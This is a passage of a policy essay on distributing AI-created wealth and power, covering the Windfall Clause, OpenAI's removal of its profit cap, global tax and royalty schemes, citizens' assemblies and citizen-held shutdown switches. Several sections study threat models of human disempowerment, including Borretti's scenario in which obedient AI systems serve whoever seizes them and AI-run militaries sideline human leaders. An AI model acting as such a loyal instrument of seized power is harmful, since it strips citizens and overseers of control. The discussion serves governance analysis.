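Suppose world output is $120 trillion, roughly its present level, and one company makes $3 trillion in profit. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1,080 billion, and $360 billion on the remaining $1,800 billion. The total is about $371 billion, or 12% of its profit. Split equally among everyone in the world, the money would come to only $45 each. If it all went to the 800 million or so people who live in extreme poverty, each would get about $460 a year, a large sum for someone living on less than $3 a day.

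The clause raises much less money if several companies share the market. If five companies made $600 billion each, each would owe $4.8 billion, and the total would fall from $371 billion to $24 billion. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, objects in *Predistribution over Redistribution* that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree.

Lower profit thresholds would allow the Windfall Clause to raise more money. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company, Saudi Aramco, with profits above 0.1% of world output. By 2025 Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet had all passed that level, but they would have owed very little under the clause. Apple, for example, would have owed about $160 million on pre-tax profits of about $133 billion.

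O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would receive the money. In one of their sketches, experts in fields such as public health and economics run a fund that pays for the most cost-effective projects anywhere. The experts come from different countries and cannot approve grants that mainly benefit their own countries. Another sketch resembles a worldwide basic income. The paper argues against relying on cash payments alone, because some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, seem to do more good per dollar.

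An American court would probably enforce the clause. American courts have traditionally upheld promises to charities, and the fund that receives the money would be a party to the contract. The government of Malawi would not be a party, so it could sue only if the contract gave it that right. Shareholders who thought the directors had promised too much would normally have three years from the signing to sue in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated.

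The directors' best defence would be that the promise was cheap when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Discounted at 10% a year, that promise costs about $650 million. If the payments would start in ten years instead of 41, the cost rises to $17 billion, and if the chance of owing them is also 20% instead of 1%, it rises to $340 billion. A company that expects to build superintelligence soon would find the clause much harder to justify to its shareholders. The paper called the project time-sensitive for this reason. No leading AI developer has announced signing the clause.

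A company that did sign the clause would gain goodwill and might face less pressure for a harsher tax or nationalisation. In some game-theoretic models, companies also race less if they sign before anyone has a clear lead, because the winner keeps less of the gains.

A signatory might try to avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary or selling its AI to a company that had not signed. A careful contract could cover the whole corporate group and count the sale price as profit. But a company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and it might defeat or ignore a court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the fund access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. This is sensible, but it depends on the company handing over the AI.

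### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. When it created a profit-making arm, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company (OpenAI, 2019, *OpenAI LP*). Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman as saying in 2020 that a successful AGI company might capture all future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

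OpenAI also said in its 2019 announcement that it might update the structure as the world changed. The cap was reportedly going to rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, although OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. If the increases compounded, the limit would have passed 600 times the investment after ten years. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to remove the cap, and OpenAI removed it in October 2025.

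Everyone with a stake in OpenAI now owns ordinary shares, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of them. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Suppose the old caps had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but would receive $260 billion with its current 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, compared with $2.6 trillion now, plus whatever the warrant adds. The new arrangement is better for the public if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse in the extreme case the caps were meant for. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz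 calls the change an expropriation of the nonprofit and doubts that OpenAI will honour the warrant.

The OpenAI Foundation has given away little of its wealth so far. Its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those grants equaled about 0.025% of its wealth. Its giving has since grown. Ifeng's *OpenAI Foundation Becomes the Largest US Charity by Assets* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over the last eight months of 2026 and has already paid out several hundred million.

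OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation's first $25 billion will go to health and to protection against AI risks. Cures could help people everywhere, but none of this money is earmarked for workers who lose their income. People abroad have little power to change that, because usually only state attorneys general can sue the managers of an American charity. OpenAI settled its new structure in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

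### A share of tax or royalties

Governments have already tried to share taxes on multinational companies. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country. If a company makes $10 billion in profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, it owes another $1 billion, less an allowance for staff and equipment. The low-tax country can collect this money first, followed by the company's home country. Any other country's share depends on the company's staff and equipment there, so a country that only buys AI over the internet would get nothing.

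A second part of the deal would have done more for such countries. It would have let them tax a quarter of the largest companies' profits above a 10% margin, with that amount divided among countries according to sales. For a company with $100 billion in revenue and $40 billion in profit, the amount to divide would be $7.5 billion. A country with 1% of the sales could tax $75 million of it, and at a 25% rate would collect about $19 million. But this part needed a treaty that could not, in practice, take effect unless the United States ratified it, and the United States never did.

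The United States has since withdrawn from most of the rest of the deal. Trump disowned it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and a year later the other countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main cross-border rules, which let one government collect tax that another had failed to collect. Low-tax countries can still collect the missing tax themselves.

A country can also tax foreign AI companies' local sales, for instance with a token tax, without waiting for an agreement. Its own residents would probably bear part of the cost, and the companies' home government might retaliate. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and most countries have less bargaining power than Canada.

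Poorer countries had doubts about the 2021 deal from the start. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refused to sign it that October. African governments then led a campaign to move tax negotiations to the United Nations, where they have more votes. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved terms for a new tax convention by 119 votes to 9. The United States voted against it and walked out of the talks two months later.

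Seabed mining offers a more generous precedent, at least on paper. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the minerals of the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind". It also requires most countries that extract oil or minerals from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore to share the proceeds. They pay nothing for five years, then 1% of the value of production, rising by one percentage point a year to 7%. An AI company with $100 billion in sales would owe $7 billion under a 7% royalty, even if it made a loss, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. Investors would therefore dislike a royalty more than a tax on profits.

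In 2025 the International Seabed Authority, created by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, was still negotiating a royalty for the deep seabed, and nobody had begun commercial mining there. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits for companies to mine the international seabed under American law instead. An AI royalty would be harder to establish because data centres, unlike the deep seabed, are inside countries that can refuse to share the gains.

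### Access instead of money

Altman's proposed forum would share the technology with countries that follow its rules. In the same article he wrote that everyone on Earth should "determine for themselves how best to use it", SiliconANGLE reports. Those aims conflict if the United States leads the forum and can decide which uses break the rules.

*International AI Institutions* describes Stafford and Trager's argument that a country far behind in AI might give up racing in return for the leader's technology. The leader stays ahead, and the other country gets AI that it could not have built. This works only while catching up looks hopeless, and good open-weight models weaken the bargain. Ho and colleagues propose a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would use money from member states and development programmes to buy or build AI for countries without it. They warn that it might spread dangerous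 technology and still fail to help the people it was meant for.

How much a country can rely on shared AI depends on whether it receives an account, chips or model weights. A developer can close an account on its own servers in minutes. Chips inside the receiving country are harder to take back, and copied model weights cannot be taken back at all. The forms that are more secure for the receiver are riskier for the giver, because an account is easy to monitor and a copied model can be misused indefinitely. Rich countries will therefore tend to offer accounts, which give receivers the least security.

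The June order showed how quickly access can end. Even a friendly supplier may put its own people first, as happened during the pandemic. COVAX, a programme to supply Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries, depended heavily on one manufacturer in India. When India restricted exports in March 2021 as its own cases surged, the countries waiting for doses could not make it deliver. COVAX delivered less than half of the two billion doses it had planned for that year.

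Even reliable access to AI does not replace income. An AI doctor could be very valuable in a district with no human doctor, but it would not pay a former call-centre worker's rent. About 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025 and could not use even a free account.

### What countries without frontier developers want

Their governments have mostly asked for the means to build and run AI themselves. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for the Global South, where computing power, talent and data are most lacking. In Kigali that April, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. That is more than twice the OpenAI Foundation's first commitment, but only about a sixth of what the windfall clause would raise in the example above.

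They also want a real part in the decisions. *International AI Institutions* cites criticism by Veale and others of a "paradox of participation", in which organisers invite people from the Global South but do not provide the resources or reforms they need to take part meaningfully. India, Brazil and Kenya attended the lunch at Évian, but as guests of the G7.

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that AI developed in the West suits African problems badly, and that importing it holds back local products and leaves the continent reliant on Western software and infrastructure. Conditions on access make this reliance worse, because the supplier can add new ones once a country's public services run on its model.

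But countries already depend on imported aircraft and medicines, and going without the best AI could also lead to deaths. Dependence is most dangerous when the only supplier can withdraw without warning. A fair agreement would require long notice before any cut-off, let an independent tribunal decide whether a country had broken the rules, and allow the country to keep running an older model on its own chips in the meantime. Malawi or Nepal could hardly get such terms alone, but a joint buyer like the one Ho and colleagues propose might.

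## Who would hold power, and whether the arrangements would last

A country that relies on foreign AI has little protection if the supplier changes its mind. Citizens of the country that owns the AI could be in much the same position, because a basic income, a dividend from a public fund and even a share in a company are all promises that people can count on only while someone else has a reason to keep them.

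### The argument from lost leverage

Some writers think no such promise would be safe once AI can do all valuable work. They reason roughly as follows:

1. Governments and business owners look after ordinary people partly because they need their work, their taxes and, in wartime, their military service.
2. Superintelligence and capable robots could do the work and fight the wars, and the companies that own them could pay the taxes.
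3. Keeping a promise to people whom nobody needs would then cost money, while breaking it would cost nothing.
4. Over decades, promises like that tend to lapse.

If this is right, a citizen's own shares are no safer than a basic income, because the state also has to enforce property rights. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, quotes an AI chief executive who accepts the first step of this argument, saying that the balance of power in a democracy is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value".

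AI companies provide some evidence for that step. OpenAI's employees got Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, and pressure from employees reportedly made Brockman stop funding his super PAC in 2026. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a call for the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. Their employers listen to them partly because they are hard to replace, which will no longer be true once AI can do their research.

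The history of military service is more reassuring. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was sending men too young to vote to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Rights can therefore outlast the need that helped create them, although the country still needed those citizens as workers and taxpayers.

Oil states come closer to a full test, because their governments can live on oil money without taxing citizens much. Qatar and Kuwait pay their citizens generous benefits, but their rulers keep most of the power, and Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. In Equatorial Guinea the ruling family became very rich while most people stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. These few cases suggest, though they can't prove, that payments can continue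 when citizens have no leverage, that rulers then decide how large the payments are, and that having strong democratic institutions before the money arrives helps a great deal.

### How unequal ownership could become

Citizens would be in an even weaker position if a few people owned nearly everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless something such as war or heavy taxation interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer adds little. As owners accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which kept inequality from spiralling.

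This correction would stop if capital could replace labour, an assumption on which the rest of the essay depends. A robot that needs no worker stays useful however many others there are, so nearly all income would go to the owners of robots and computers. This could happen even if some jobs remained, as long as every product had a machine-made version that buyers found about as good. But if people kept insisting on human work for some important things, that work would be scarce and well paid, and labour's share of income might rise.

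Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures:

| What is unequal | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Income in South Africa in 2014, the highest on record for any country | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of publicly traded shares | Above 0.9 |

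If all income came from capital, and every American owned the same mix of assets in different amounts, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. In practice, it would probably be even more unequal, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an AI economy. The fastest-growing companies are also often private, and only large investors can buy into them.

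Inequality could then keep rising. If a rich family's wealth grows by 30% a year and an ordinary family's by 20%, both soon become much richer, but the ratio of their wealth doubles about every nine years.

Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax, to protect investment. A consumption tax can equalise what people can buy, but it would let someone who reinvests everything keep gaining control of the economy. The best tax for growth may therefore be a poor way to preserve democracy.

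A capital tax would also be hard to keep in place. If one country raises its tax, an investor with equal amounts of capital there and in a second country could send all new investment to the second. At a 5% return, the second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in about a decade. At a 100% return, which a fully automated economy might allow, this would take less than a year. Today's tax havens are small enough for governments to punish, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

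### Whether owners would be safe

Some people respond by trying to own as much as possible before AGI arrives. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that this would help them for long. During the Industrial Revolution, factory owners started with far less than the great landowners and quickly overtook them. The landowners kept their land, but factories were a new kind of capital that earned much higher returns. AI could also create new kinds of capital, leaving today's shareholders with a shrinking part of the economy even if nobody took anything from them.

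In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (June 2026), the blogger Fernando Borretti imagines an economy in which machines do all the work, the state enforces the law, and a small group of shareholders own the factories but have no army and do nothing that anyone needs. Borretti thinks that if a war came and the government wanted the factories, it would seize them, and the AI systems would carry on working for the new owner.

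States already seize property from rich people who cannot defend themselves. Russia arrested its richest man, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in 2003, and a state-owned rival soon owned the main part of his oil company, Yukos. Governments that do this usually suffer for it later, because people stop investing and working hard if they expect the state to take the results. Borretti replies that obedient machines would work just as hard after a seizure, so the penalty would disappear.

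Borretti argues that politicians and generals would lose power next. People are slow and need sleep, so a state that let AI make its military decisions would beat one that waited for humans to make them. Competition between states would leave the humans nominally in charge with a ceremonial role. Borretti answers the objection that democracies have generally done better than dictatorships by pointing out that all the competitors so far have been human.

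This story is coherent, but developers and governments could interrupt it at several points. The seizure works only if the machines obey whoever controls the state. Developers could train them to refuse illegal orders, and MacAskill's draft treaty suggests a ban on AI that is loyal to one person or country. The last stage also depends on unrestrained military competition. Trump and Xi's November understanding about keeping humans involved in major military operations is a weak restraint, but it addresses that danger. Borretti also asserts without argument that the rich have little political power, which is hard to reconcile with the super PACs of 2026. He is more convincing on the narrower point that shares protect their owner only as long as the law does.

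### Reasons the payments might continue

One reply to the argument from lost leverage is that rich countries already support pensioners and disabled people, although most adults in those countries still work. Trammell and Ho explain how such support could be stable even if the people who receive it have no power. If one rich person cheats on tax, the others in effect punish the cheat, because their taxes pay for the courts. Each of them keeps paying because the others would punish anyone who stopped.

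The weakness of this arrangement is that the payers could change the rules together. Suppose ten owners each pay $1 billion a year to support everyone else. If one stops paying, the others punish that owner, but if all ten agree to stop, each keeps $1 billion a year and nobody is left to punish them. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end an arrangement that rested only on their cooperation.

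Today the law would stand in their way, since courts regularly rule against wealthy people and against governments. But rulings take effect only because officials, police and soldiers carry them out, and these people can also refuse an unlawful order. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay objects that states will come to depend less on human officials and soldiers around the same time that companies stop depending on human workers. Governments could slow this by reserving some posts in the courts, the police and the armed forces for people, even where machines would be cheaper. They would probably need a treaty to do so, because each would otherwise fear falling behind.

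Keeping the promises might also become very cheap. Household consumption is about two thirds of output in the United States. If the economy grew tenfold, the government could give everyone today's average level of consumption for about 7% of output. The powerful would then need only a little goodwill to provide for everyone, but Equatorial Guinea's rulers could also have afforded to be generous and were not.

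The third step of the argument is too strong, because habit, law and goodwill might all make a promise harder to break. But they don't guarantee that it will be kept. The safest time to write strong protections into law is while governments and companies still need people's work.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

No electorate includes everyone whom superintelligence would affect. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

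Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter chases the hare only for fear that somebody else will. These illustrative payoffs to one developer have the same structure:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
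| Developer slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Developer races | 6 | 5 |

If the developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from slowing down and 5 + p from racing. It should slow down only if p is above about 56%. With five rivals who decide independently, any of whom could spoil the slowdown, it would need to be about 89% sure that each would slow down. That explains why Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk could all agree in September that the industry should slow down, and then keep racing.

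In a stag hunt, the players need reassurance more than punishment. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. But Landemore and Tang point out that these evaluators cannot reassure a rival government when the companies engage them and set the thresholds they use. They want a witness whom every side finds credible.

The comparison fails if getting ahead is worth more than a shared slowdown. If the 6 in the table were 12, the developer would do better by racing whatever its rival did, so reassurance would be useless without a penalty for racing. Bessent insists that American laboratories keep their lead, which suggests that Washington sees the race this way. Whether he is right depends on how likely superintelligence is to ruin the winner too.

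Citizens' assemblies normally draw their members by lottery, then adjust the result to match the population in age, sex and region. A worldwide draw of 1,000 people in proportion to population would pick about 42 Americans and 170 Chinese. That is fair to other countries, but the American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, would have little reason to accept the result. Members from authoritarian countries might also not feel free to speak, which is a bigger obstacle than translation. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which favours such assemblies, counts ten European panels with about 2,000 randomly chosen members in all.

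A month before the essay with Tang, Landemore described a three-stage process in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do, and turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would then debate and correct the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the text.

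The first stage is fast because the companies already reach so many people, but it leaves out everyone who is offline and lets interested parties control the summary. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that found that 25 leading models often showed more extreme values than the average person in any of the 88 countries surveyed. Weinberg (2026) warns that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

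Speed is a problem for the later stages. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* sensibly has assemblies judge what society values and how much risk it will accept, since they can do that without diagnosing a technical emergency. The FRONTIER Act would leave one such judgement to an evaluator hired by the developer, who would decide whether a model's benefits outweigh a chance of catastrophe. An assembly would have a better claim to decide how large a chance is acceptable, and evaluators could then apply that limit to particular models.

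Very little would bind the companies to the constitution at first. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners cite. Countries or companies that refused to take part could lose diplomatic credibility and access to chips and joint safety research. But the United States and its companies control much of what the others would threaten to withhold. The binding treaties based on the 1948 declaration also did not take effect until 1976, and AI developers may not leave that much time.

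There are stronger ways to bind a company. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that a global citizens' assembly replace or join OpenAI's appointed directors. But the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman shows that a board's formal powers may not be enough. One Project's *How to Make AI* combines a Global AI Assembly with public ownership stakes that carry a say in running the companies. An assembly that could instruct directors chosen by a fund like Sanders's would have real power over a developer. A national law could also require regulators to apply the assembly's limits, which would be simpler but would work only within one country.

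### What earlier assemblies achieved

Assemblies have changed laws when someone with power had agreed to act on the results. The Living Library credits Irish assemblies set up in 2012 and 2016 with leading to successful referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. Politicians had avoided both subjects for years. Voters had the final say, and they don't always follow an assembly's recommendations. In 2024 they heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of a later assembly, though the government had changed the assembly's wording.

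France shows what can happen without a binding commitment. In 2019 and 2020, a convention of 150 citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate change. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, including a 4% tax on dividends. Members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its response. *Democracy without division* (Rentoul, 2026) describes the convention as Macron's unsuccessful attempt to bypass the protesters who had blocked his fuel tax.

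In 2024 Taiwan used an assembly to consider what to do about online scam adverts, many of which used AI-made fakes of real people. The government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask for views. Tang says it then chose 447 people who matched the wider population, and each had to persuade the nine others at their table before an idea went further. According to Tang, 85% supported the final package and the other 15% said they could live with it, parties across the legislature backed it, and adverts that impersonated people fell by 94% within a year. This is the organiser's own account, and other measures may have contributed to the fall. Fraud is also an easy subject to agree on, because hardly anyone openly defends it.

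Other assemblies have produced recommendations that nobody had to follow. In 2025, EPFL, a Swiss university, published 20 proposals from a 40-member assembly on AI. Companies have run larger exercises. Landemore recalls that in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans and found it less biased in some areas than the standard version. But a small team at Anthropic, with some outside advice, wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026. OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of consulting the public, and Landemore, who advised the programme, says nothing that matched the scale of OpenAI's reach followed.

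Sceptics also doubt that an assembly can speak for people who were not in it. Welp (2026), in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism*, argues that citizens' assemblies do not restore trust. With 1,000 seats for 8 billion people, almost nobody would know a member. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* recommends paying more attention to publics that endure, because an assembly meets only for a limited time. That criticism is especially serious here because an assembly that has dissolved cannot put pressure on a government that breaks its word five years later, as unions, parties and campaign groups can.

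A permanent citizens' assembly would partly address this problem. A Global Citizens' Assembly has existed since September 2024, with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. However, Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* finds little sign so far that citizens' deliberations on AI come with a strategy for dealing with power. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to include such deliberations in the United Nations' talks on AI, published recommendations for the next round in July 2026 and was still designing its community assemblies in September.

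### Switches in citizens' hands

An assembly relies on others to carry out its decisions. At the far end of Trammell and Ho's ranking, citizens would instead control the machines themselves, through switches that would let each person shut down or even destroy some valuable equipment. Trammell and Ho warn that building the switches badly would carry immense risks.

Trammell and Patel give the reasoning behind it. People can have power because production needs them or because they can destroy things, and the power to destroy could survive full automation. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus. They compare power to physical fitness, which used to come from work and now takes deliberate effort. The reader who replied beneath the essay objects that a virus would endanger people far more than it would endanger a state run by machines, and that a government facing such threats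 would want fewer people, or more tightly controlled ones. Switches avoid the first objection because they stop machines and harm nobody directly, but a government would still have every reason to disable them.

If each of 340 million Americans had a switch controlling an equal part of an industry with 10% spare capacity, about 34 million would have to act together before output fell, so one angry or careless person could do no harm. But a hacker who gained access to all the switches could stop the whole industry, so the switches would need to work independently of each other. Hospitals and water supplies would need exemptions, which a government could abuse by exempting its most important machines.

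Growth would also reduce citizens' power. If the stock of machines doubled every year and new ones came without switches, citizens would control half of it after one year and about 3% after five. To prevent this, the law would have to require a switch on every new machine, and inspectors would have to check the factories. Citizens would have to insist on both while their switches still covered most of the economy.
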